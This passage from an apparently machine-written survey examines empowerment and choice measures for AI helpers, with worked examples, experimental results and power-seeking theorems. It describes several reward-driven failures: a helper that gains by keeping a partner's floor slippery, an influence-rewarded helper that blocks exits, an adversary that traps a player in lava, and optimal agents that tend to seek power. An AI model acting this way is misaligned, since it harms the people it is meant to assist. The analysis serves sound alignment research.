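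When transitions are noisy, the two measures can rank the same situations in opposite orders. Suppose the partner is on open floor and can step in any of four directions, and the helper controls a switch that makes the floor slippery. While the switch is on, the partner slides to one of the four neighbouring cells at random, whichever action it takes. Its next state has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing its action does not reduce this entropy, so its empowerment and effective empowerment are both zero.

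Let the partner also have somewhere to go, so that it takes one direction 97 times in 100 and each of the others once. These are its scores over one step:

| Measure | Firm floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 4 states | 4 states |
| Entropic choice | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Immediate choice | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits, while the partner keeps its habits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.24 bits | 0 bits |
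| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A helper rewarded for entropic choice would earn about eight times as much reward per step by leaving the switch on. This gain is larger when the partner is more purposeful, since a partner that wandered uniformly would have 2 bits whether the switch was on or off. The correction that Franzmeyer and colleagues use, conditioning on the helper's actions, does not remove the incentive, because an observer who knows that the switch is on still cannot tell which way the partner will slide.

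The slippery floor affects the other two measures of choice less. Discrete choice gives the helper no reason to touch the switch, though it would reward noise that could throw the partner further than it could walk. Immediate choice doesn't change at first, but if a Boltzmann-rational partner learns that its moves have no effect, its immediate choice will also rise to 2 bits, just as it would behind a door that never opens. A helper rewarded for either form of empowerment would keep the floor firm.

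This argument rests only on the definitions. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not give their helpers a source of noise to control, so their experiments neither confirm nor rule out the behaviour. Yang and colleagues make a related argument about measures of reachability. They note that someone may still be able to reach a state only because other agents or outside forces bring them there, and a measure based only on states would not detect this loss of influence.

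Real noise is usually partial. If the floor is slippery half the time and the partner chooses its direction uniformly, its entropic choice stays at 2 bits, the same as on a firm floor, but its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.45. A helper that maximised entropic choice would therefore have no reason to repair the floor.

Empowerment counts any influence, however pointless. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Scaling Empowered Agents* by choosing which parts of the state count. A simulated four-legged "ant" maximising its own empowerment walked to the middle of its arena when they counted all its joint angles, its position and the position of a ball, but went to the ball when they counted only the ball's position. Measures of choice also require someone to decide which differences between states matter.

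### What the helper needs to know

Franzmeyer and colleagues object that empowerment requires both a simulator and a maximisation over all distributions of the partner's actions. Effective empowerment needs no maximisation. In a small world, a helper can also estimate it without a simulator if it sees the partner's actions as well as its states. The helper counts how often the partner takes each action in each state and records where each action leads.

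Counting estimates mutual information less reliably than it estimates entropy. Suppose the helper has seen the partner take each of the four actions once on the slippery floor and, by chance, slide to a different cell each time. Each action then seems certain to lead to its own cell, so the estimate is 2 bits, although the true value is zero. Small samples tend to make mutual information look too high, so a helper that maximised this estimate might favour unfamiliar situations, as might a helper that relied on a policy-estimation network.

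Like entropic choice, effective empowerment depends on how the partner usually behaves, so it is zero for a partner that never varies its behaviour. On the firm floor, the purposeful partner can go anywhere and has 2 bits of empowerment, but it has only 0.24 bits of effective empowerment. Garg and colleagues call the empowerment of a current policy a potentially very weak bound on the maximum.

### Assistance via Empowerment

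Du and colleagues gave their helper the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first part covers the helper's other concerns, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment. In their grid, where a person was trapped behind blocks, the helper sampled 1,000 trajectories from a state, counted the distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. In a deterministic grid, this is close to the logarithm of discrete choice for a person who moves at random. But the count also includes the positions of the blocks, which the helper moves. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that the method behaved differently at different look-ahead horizons in their own grids because it mixes the two agents' influence in this way.

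Sampling 1,000 trajectories per state was too slow for training alongside real people, so Du and colleagues devised a cheaper proxy. It has three steps:

1. From the current state, simulate a small number of trajectories with random actions.
2. Write the final state of each trajectory as a list of numbers.
3. Compute the variance of these final states and use it as the empowerment bonus.

The proxy does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes equal noise in every state. If some states are noisier than others, it will favour the noisier ones, much as entropic choice does. Variance also depends more on how far apart the possible outcomes are than on how many there are. If a partner is equally likely to end up at position 0 or position 10 on a line, the variance of its position is 25, but if it is equally likely to end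 up at any of the eleven positions from 0 to 10, the variance is only 10.

In the grid, the proxy slowed the person down but rarely caused failure. With the full count, a person trapped in a corner reached the goal in all 100 trials and took 5.24 steps on average. With the proxy, the person succeeded in 99% of trials and took 8.79 steps. A person trapped in the centre always reached the goal with either method, but the proxy raised the average from 4.8 steps to 6.71. A helper that knew the goal brought the person there in 4.1 steps from the corner and 1.91 from the centre. Du and colleagues attribute the proxy's occasional failure to its inaccuracy, which can lead the helper to block the goal.

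The second test used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's inputs and could override them. It could not see where the flags were, but its reward depended on the craft landing between them. The study compared this reward with and without an empowerment bonus, calculated as the variance of the lander's final position over ten random trajectories. The test therefore does not show what the bonus would achieve alone.

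With simulated pilots, the effect of the bonus depended on the kind of error the pilot made. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of episodes when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. For a pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people, who each practised for 25 episodes and played 50 with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. Players landed successfully in 17% of episodes with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot trained with the bonus, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7 on average, against 5.55 for the ordinary one. They rated their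 own control higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over sideways movement, and that most of them could adapt to this. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in stable flight can still reach more final positions than one that has landed.

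### Learning effective empowerment from experience

Simulating random trajectories becomes less informative as an environment grows, because random actions seldom lead anywhere useful. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with neural networks that learn from what the helper and the person actually do. Their objective is a discounted sum of one-action effective empowerment:

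$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's current action, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely than distant ones. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the future state is about ten steps ahead on average. The formula also avoids the problem of the partner in the wind, because it uses a single action that comes before the future state.

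The method trains networks to produce three vectors. The vector $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ represents the present state together with the actions of the helper (the robot, $R$) and the person, $\phi'(s,a^R)$ leaves out the person's action, and $\psi(s^+)$ represents a future state. Training is contrastive. Each batch contains moments from past play, each paired with a state that followed it, and the networks learn to match each moment to its own future state among all those in the batch. The score for a match is the inner product of the moment's vector and the future state's vector. After enough training, the score equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more likely the future state is after that moment than in general.

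Subtracting one score from the other gives the helper's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H) - \phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \approx \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

The ratio compares the probability of a future state given the person's action with its probability when the action is unknown. Suppose that $s^+$ is the next state and that the person picks one of four directions uniformly. On a firm floor, the state that follows has probability 1 given the action and 1/4 without it, so the logarithm of the ratio is 2 bits. On a slippery floor, both probabilities are 1/4 and the logarithm is zero. The method removes noise from the reward without a model of the noise or a simulator. The helper alternates between improving the vectors and improving its policy on the resulting reward.

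The first test extended the block-moving grid from two blocks to five, seven and ten. With two blocks, the new method reached a similar final reward to Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. On the harder layouts, the new method did much better, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that moved at random. A version of the new method that chose the most empowering action at each step, without considering later steps, did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

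The second test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A policy trained by imitation played the person. Myers and colleagues report these average rewards for four kinds of helper:

| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
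| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The contrastive helper beat the random helper by 21%, 40% and 32%, a solid gain but much smaller than the gap between the two empowerment methods. In the Cramped Room, the older method's helper achieved only 7% of what the random helper did, so it must have been getting in the way. In the Coordination Ring, the contrastive helper learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

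The method requires access to the person's actions, and the helper must learn by trial and error alongside the person. No real people took part in the experiments. Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem linking effective empowerment to the person's average reward, under assumptions examined in a later section.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* removed the need for trial and error. It takes the effective empowerment of a writer's next piece of text $x$ over the later text $F$ and bounds it by an entropy:

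$$I(x; F) = H(x) - H(x \mid F) \le H(x)$$

with every term conditioned on the text so far. In a document that only grows, as in the formal model behind the method, the later text still contains $x$. The subtracted term is then zero and the bound is exact. What the method estimates is therefore the entropy of the writer's next action, which is immediate choice under another name. That is a reasonable substitute for text, where a typed word reliably appears on the page, but the method would offer no protection against noise in a setting that had any.

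The assistants in the experiments were trained on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, although the method is meant for text written by people. In simulated tests with another language model's help, the strongest result came from a small assistant, Llama 3.1 8B. It more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt compared with the best alternative training. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant than an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.08% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. But its suggestions were also shorter, at 44 characters compared with 82, so it is unclear from the human study how much of the benefit came from stopping at a decision and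 how much from being brief.

Yang and colleagues went back to simulation but corrected for noise. For each first move open to an agent, their estimator simulates many three-step continuations in which everyone moves at random, records where the agent ends up, and computes how much the first move reveals about the final position. Because it keeps a separate distribution for each first move, noise that affects all moves alike cancels out, which doesn't happen with a count or a variance. The formal definition uses the agent's own policy instead of random moves. Random moves were more practical here because the simulated people were route planners, and under the formal definition a planner that always took the same shortest path would have no effective empowerment.

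Two papers from October 2026 return to the maximised measure and estimate it at larger scale, but for an agent's own empowerment. Ji and colleagues train an agent in a repertoire of skills and score a state by how well a classifier can identify the agent's current skill from what happens next. This score is a lower bound on empowerment, but a helper could not easily use it for its partner because it would have to practise skills with the partner's body. Garg and colleagues instead learn from recorded states and actions, without further interaction or knowledge of the policy that produced them. Such records are closer to what a helper could collect by watching its partner. But they would describe what the partner could do given the helper's behaviour at the time, and that behaviour changes as the helper learns.

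## Maximising one's own options, the partner's, or both

An agent can maximise its own empowerment, as in the two papers from October 2026, or its partner's, as Du and colleagues' helper does. It can also combine the two, or maximise its influence over the partner. To keep these objectives apart, write $\mathcal{E}_{X\to Y}$ for the most information that the actions of $X$ can carry about the later situation of $Y$. A helper $H$ with a partner $P$ can then value three quantities:

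- $\mathcal{E}_{H\to H}$, its own empowerment
- $\mathcal{E}_{P\to P}$, the partner's empowerment
- $\mathcal{E}_{H\to P}$, its potential influence on the partner's situation, known as transfer empowerment.

Suppose the partner is in a locked room and the helper stands outside with the only key. Transfer empowerment is already high, because the helper decides whether the door opens. The partner's empowerment rises only when the helper unlocks the door.

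### Game companions and adversaries

The companion that Guckelsberger and colleagues built in 2016 maximises a weighted sum of all three, which they call coupled empowerment:

$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{P\to P} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{H\to P} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{H\to H}$$

The companion goes with a player through a dungeon where the two of them and their enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. It looks two steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected weighted sum. The weights were found by trial and error.

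The player's term made the companion protect the player. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, because a dead player has no empowerment. It did this at any positive weight on the player's term, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. The same term kept the companion out of the player's way, usually on a diagonal square, where it didn't block the player's moves.

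A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room, because a narrow corridor leaves few ways to move. When the transfer term had a weight of 0.3 or more, the companion followed the player through the corridor, since it could influence the player only from close by.

When enemies threatened both characters and the player was about to die, the companion sacrificed itself because the player's empowerment had a larger weight than its own. Suppose each character has 3 bits of empowerment while alive. The sum is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ if only the player survives and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ if only the companion does. The transfer term is zero in both cases, since a dead companion cannot act and nothing can change what a dead player senses. When the player would only have been wounded, the companion escaped first and then returned to rescue the player.

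The plain formula needed two corrections. In many games, a wounded character acts as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero, so the companion ignored wounds that would not soon be fatal. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because its predictions gave equal weight to everything the player might do, including shooting it. To fix this, the researchers excluded from its predictions any player action that would probably kill it. This assumes that the player is friendly, so the companion has some information about the player's intentions even though it has no model of the player's goals. The evidence comes from staged scenes, with no human players and no other companions for comparison.

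Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight:

$$-0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{P\to P} + 0.1\,\mathcal{E}_{H\to P} + 0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{H\to H}$$

The other weights changed as well but stayed positive. On a platform surrounded by lava, the adversary moved up to the player and blocked its path. When it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal, it pushed the player in and then healed it enough to keep it alive, but not enough for it to return to the platform. Having a living player it could control increased the adversary's own empowerment. When the experimenters reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

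Healing would normally look like help, so a single action is poor evidence of an agent's objective. The positive transfer term is equally poor evidence, because it keeps both the companion and the adversary within reach of the player. In another scene, the adversary used this term to find the floor triggers that fired distant turrets at the player.

### Adding empowerment to a shared task

Agents that train together can come to rely on each other's habits and fail when a partner acts differently. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, tried to prevent this by adding an empowerment term to the reward that all the agents share for a task. They tested two terms. Their transfer empowerment measures how much one agent's action could affect another agent's next action, whereas the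 game companion's version concerns what the player senses. Joint empowerment treats the group as a single agent:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{joint}}(s) = \max_{\omega}\, I(S_{t+1};\, A^1_t,\dots,A^N_t \mid S_t=s)$$

where $\omega$ ranges over distributions of the agents' combined actions.

The joint value can exceed the sum of the individual ones. Suppose two agents each have a switch, and a lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If each agent sets its switch at random, the other cannot control the lamp, so both have zero empowerment over it. Together they have 1 bit. (What Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment, and try as a remedy for harm to bystanders, is the sum of individual values.)

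Joint empowerment also does not depend on which agent has the options. Two agents that can each independently bring about four outcomes have 16 combinations, or 4 bits of joint empowerment. The value is the same if one agent can bring about 16 outcomes and the other can affect nothing. Joint empowerment could therefore reward a partner's loss of options if another agent gained enough.

In the first test of the joint term, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told who should go where. The baseline was MADDPG, a standard method in which agents learn with access to each other's observations and then act on their own. Adding joint empowerment cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. Transfer empowerment helped less, with 43.3% collisions and 89.9% success. In a driving simulator with three cars, the joint term reduced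 collisions from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles. The term encourages agents to keep their distance because crowding leaves them little room to manoeuvre.

*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results for transfer empowerment when a speaker had to guide a listener by sending symbols. The easiest task had three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker could name the target. The listener ended up farther from the target with transfer empowerment than without it, at an average distance of 0.41 against 0.22. On a middle task the results were close (0.46 against 0.44). The hardest task had six landmarks that the listener could not see, five symbols and several obstacles, so the speaker had to steer. On this task, transfer empowerment reduced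 the distance from 0.52 to 0.44 and the rate of hitting obstacles from 0.60 to 0.27. The listener had learned to treat one symbol as a signal to stop, whereas the baseline listener never used its waiting action.

A reward for responsiveness seems most useful when the task requires continual responses, though the learning curves average only three training runs. The agents also received the task reward in all these experiments, so the results do not show how well either term would work for a helper that does not know the goal.

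### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation even for a single agent. Sampling takes less, but Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* that random samples can easily miss a bridge that few action sequences cross. With several agents, each one's control also depends on what the others do.

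Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make the problem tractable by treating other agents' actions as interference, like other people's calls on a shared radio frequency. Their method has three steps:

1. Work out how the system would move if nobody acted, and assume that small actions shift this path in proportion to their size.
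2. Give each agent a limited budget of random action, and add a little noise to what it senses.
3. For each agent in turn, find the distribution of actions that carries the most information about its own future, treating everyone else's actions as extra noise. Repeat until no agent can gain by changing its distribution alone.

A standard algorithm called water-filling solves the third step for one agent at a time. It spends the budget on the actions that have the largest effect relative to the noise. For two agents and a single quantity to control, the formula reduces to

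$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 b}{\sigma^2 + h^2 b'}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's budget, $g$ is the strength of its effect on its own future, and $\sigma^2$ is the sensor noise. The other agent has budget $b'$ and affects the first with strength $h$. If $g^2b = 15$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first agent has 2 bits of empowerment without interference. Interference of $h^2b' = 4$ reduces this to 1 bit.

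A self-interested agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment in the next state, and an altruistic agent takes the action that most increases its partner's. The calculation of the partner's empowerment still treats the helper's later actions as noise, so it includes the benefit of putting the partner in a better position but not the help the helper could give afterwards.

In the simplest test, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment measured its control over its pendulum's angle. This control is greatest near upright, where a small push decides which way a pendulum falls. Shah and colleagues varied each agent's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended within one radian of vertical.

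When both agents were self-interested and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually stood upright and held the other down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both reach the upright position, but each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. No agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5 reached the upright position.

In the other condition, the left agent still maximised its own empowerment, while the right agent maximised the left one's. The left pendulum now reached upright over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it had failed beside a self-interested neighbour. A stronger helper could raise a weaker partner. The helper's reward did not specify the upright position, but both agents were maximising the left agent's empowerment, so their aims matched by design. The experiment does not test whether such a helper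 would assist a partner whose goal was to hang still.

### A flock that serves one member

Shah and colleagues also simulated flocks in which agents move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' average direction. Each agent can adjust its turning, and its empowerment measures how much control it has over its heading. The calculation remains manageable because distant agents barely affect one another. The average effect between agents in the second-nearest distance band was about 700 times weaker than in the nearest band.

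Without empowerment maximisation, the flock soon moved in a single direction and its members lost most of their individual control. When all 125 members maximised their own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

In a flock of 100, one agent maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised that agent's empowerment too, which rose as a result. The 99 aligned with each other while the favoured agent moved against them, so they gave up some of their own freedom of direction to increase that agent's. The altruistic objective leaves out the helpers' own options, whereas the game companion's weighted sum includes them, which is why the companion would sacrifice itself only when the player's term had a large weight.

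### Agents with a task of their own

The helpers of Franzmeyer and colleagues have nothing else to do. Most useful machines have work of their own, and for them the question is how much to give up for others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent the reward

$$r = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{own}} + \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{other}}]$$

where the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight its own reward and the other agent's expected reward. The expectation covers several reward functions that the other agent might have, each with a probability. The agent thus needs a list of possible goals, unlike a helper that maximises choice, but need not know which is correct.

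In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop and then leave. The workshop had a single key, and an agent that never got it lost 100 points. The second agent followed a fixed policy, while the considerate agent learned its own with $\alpha_1 = 1$:

| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the considerate agent did | Its reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
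| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowered the considerate agent's reward by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90, so it was worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1/90. Waiting lowered the considerate agent's reward by 8 points and raised the other's by 8, so it required a weight above 1 and did not improve the total. A very small weight secured almost all the benefit here because returning the key reduced the considerate agent's own reward so little.

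Another version of the method, for cases where others act only after the considerate agent has finished, adds their expected future return to the agent's reward at the end of its task. If that return is negative, this can give the agent an incentive never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the agent is penalised for every step, future rewards are not discounted and the agent can always finish. They also propose a more cautious reward that penalises the agent for making others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. They leave open how an agent would acquire a realistic list of other people's goals, and how to compare rewards that different agents measure on different scales. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to planning and defines harmful side effects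 by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

The agent in Tong, Lu and colleagues' *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does not use a list of others' goals. It learns how valuable each position would be to itself under randomly chosen rewards, and uses these values to judge someone else's position. A person trapped in a vat scores badly because they cannot reach any reward, wherever it is. This resembles a measure of choice, though it assumes that the other person has the same abilities as the agent.

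The agent's own task was to reach a target quickly. In a layout where rescue required a detour, an agent with only this task freed the trapped person in 3.5% of episodes, and one with the full reward did so in 99.7%. The full reward also penalised irreversible damage such as smashing a vat. When nobody was trapped and a vat stood in the way, the agent with this penalty left the vat intact in 99% of episodes. However, the penalty did not reduce damage in the rescue layout, where 52% of vats stayed intact with it and 56% without it.

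### Influence that need not benefit anyone

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. The agent compares the other's probable actions, given what it actually did, with the average over what it might have done instead:

$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^P \mid a^H, s)\;\big\|\;p(a^P \mid s)\,\big]$$

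The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The average of this reward is the mutual information between the agents' actions. The reward contains no term for whether the other agent gains.

Suppose a partner reaches a junction with two exits. If the helper blocks one at random and the partner takes the other, the helper's action determines the partner's, and the influence is 1 bit. If the helper always steps aside, the influence is zero. A reward for influence therefore favours blocking, although blocking halves the partner's discrete choice.

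Influence can still promote cooperation when agents have reasons to respond to useful information. Jaques and colleagues added an influence reward to each agent's ordinary reward in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they restrain themselves or share the work. This led to higher collective reward in both games. In one case, the influential agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there were apples beyond their view.

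Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influencing others through actions can be uncooperative. They consider influence through messages safer, because a listener can ignore a message that does not help it. Agents influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This safeguard may depend on agents interacting repeatedly, so that an unreliable speaker loses its influence. It would not apply to a helper that can physically block its partner.

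Transfer empowerment measures potential influence, while the social-influence reward measures actual influence. At the junction, a helper has 1 bit of transfer empowerment whenever it is able to block either exit, whether or not it does so. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that actual influence requires both agents to keep varying their actions even after they have found a good strategy, which potential influence does not. In their 2022 experiments, agents with the social-influence reward finished farthest from the target in all three tasks, at an average distance of 1.08 in the hardest. But a helper rewarded only for transfer empowerment would have no reason to step aside rather than block, as long as it stayed within reach of the exits. That reason has to come from another part of its reward, such as the partner's own empowerment.

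## Does more choice serve a goal the helper does not know?

A helper that maximises its partner's choice or empowerment is useful only if a partner with more options does better at whatever it is trying to do. Franzmeyer and colleagues base this assumption on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Researchers in AI safety usually discuss the hypothesis as a danger, because a system that gathers resources may take them from people. For a helper it is an opportunity. If almost any agent would benefit from something, the helper can provide it without knowing what the agent is after. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these intermediate goals. Their argument has three premises and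 a conclusion:

1. Most goals are easier to reach from a state with more options.
2. The partner acts well enough to use the options it has.
3. The helper's measure of choice rises and falls with those options.
4. A helper that raises the measure therefore tends to raise the partner's reward.

The conclusion describes a tendency, and Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that it can fail in the worst case. The strength of the tendency depends first on what "most goals" means.

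### Why open positions suit most goals

The theoretical support comes from a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which a small example can illustrate. An agent stands at a junction. Going left takes it through a lobby into room A, and going right takes it to a hall, from which it can enter room B or room C. The agent stays for good in the room it enters, and it cares only about which room that is. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent in some order. Going left is best in the two orders that make A worth 3, and going right is best in the other four.

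Suppose some set of rewards makes going left better. If the rewards of A and B are swapped, and those of the lobby and the hall are swapped too, going right earns what going left earned before, so right becomes better. Every set of rewards that favours left therefore has its own mirror image that favours right, so left can't be better for more than half of the sets.

The general theorem compares whole futures. A policy that starts in a given state visits every state some number of times, with later visits discounted, and the agent's options are all the patterns of visits that its policies can produce. Suppose that the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after action $a'$, meaning that they match once some pairs of states have exchanged names. Suppose also that the agent can get to the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then for every reward function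 $R$ and every discount factor,

$$\#\{\phi : \text{only } a \text{ is optimal under } \phi R\} \;\ge\; \#\{\phi : \text{only } a' \text{ is optimal under } \phi R\}$$

where $\phi$ runs over all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and "only" concerns the choice between these two actions. This is the sense in which most reward functions favour keeping options open.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state. It is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best return that the agent could get from there:

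$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is the return under optimal play. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the hall has a power of 2/3, which is the expected maximum of two such numbers, and the lobby has a power of 1/2.

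Franzmeyer and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that an optimal agent chooses the action that leads to more states. This summary is too broad, because the theorem ranks two actions only if the larger set of states contains a copy of the smaller one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies decision trees instead of Markov decision processes, likewise finds many situations in which no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options.

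An action that leads to more power is not always optimal more often. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The final outcomes available from the less powerful state are also available from the more powerful one. Yet with random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3. For most rewards, the more powerful state is a detour. A helper that steers its partner through a well-connected hub may similarly delay it in reaching a goal that it could have reached directly.

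### Whose goals, and whose actions?

The theorem concerns an average over reward functions, and counting rearrangements gives the same weight to goals that many agents have and goals that none has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. Thorstad (2026) develops this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100 respectively. Swapping the values describes someone who prefers robbery, but it does not show that the actual person prefers helping by luck. Adding blackmail and murder as options would produce many more rearrangements that favour crime without making the person any more dangerous.

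Thorstad's argument is about predicting what a particular agent will do. A helper has to act without knowing its partner's goal, so it can reasonably use an average over possible goals. But that average has to weight each goal roughly by how common it is among real partners, and a uniform count over states does so only by coincidence.

The theorem also compares two actions of the same agent, whereas a helper changes what its partner's actions can achieve. If the helper only adds options, an optimal partner that knows about them can ignore any it doesn't want, so its best possible return cannot fall, whatever its goal. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem's, which covers most reward functions but not all. Opening a shut door adds options in this way, provided that the open door lets in nothing harmful.

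Many helpful acts do not fit this description, because they remove some options while adding others. A helper that pushes a block away from a person may leave it on a square the person wants to reach. Such an act cannot be guaranteed to help with every goal, so the helper again needs weights to compare the goals that become easier with those that become harder.

### Partners that cannot use their options

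The formal definition of power assumes that an agent acts optimally, but real partners do not make the best use of every option. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader of their paper buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent that can go to one of two places. In the first, half of its actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The second has three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second place has more power by the formal definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly discover only one outcome there, so the first place offers it more. They therefore propose a variant of power that uses the policy the agent would actually adopt for each reward function instead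 of the optimal one.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the tendency beyond optimal agents to decision rules ranging from random choice to choices based on learning. It is sufficient for the rule to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the objective can redirect its choices towards other outcomes. Imperfect agents may therefore also tend towards larger sets of outcomes, but the result does not show that they do well once they get there.

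Extra options can in fact harm the kind of partner that Franzmeyer and colleagues assume. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational partner picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 only 73% of the time. If a helper adds eight more worthless options, each leading to a state of its own, the partner picks the good one with probability

$$\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 0.23$$

The partner's expected reward falls by about two thirds, even though both measures of its choice increase greatly: discrete choice rises from 2 to 10, and the entropy of its next action rises from 0.84 to 3.22 bits. With $\beta = 5$, the probability that it chooses the rewarded option falls only from 99% to 94%. The premise that partners can use their options is therefore safer for a partner that has trained thoroughly in the same environment than for a person facing unfamiliar options.

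### A bound on average reward

The most direct result about helping comes from Myers and colleagues, who prove in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that effective empowerment limits how badly a person can do on average. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the person's expected return, averaged over starting states and over the reward functions that the person might have. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the discounted sum of effective empowerment that their helper maximises. Then

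$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J} \qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad \mathcal{J} \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

The theorem makes four assumptions:

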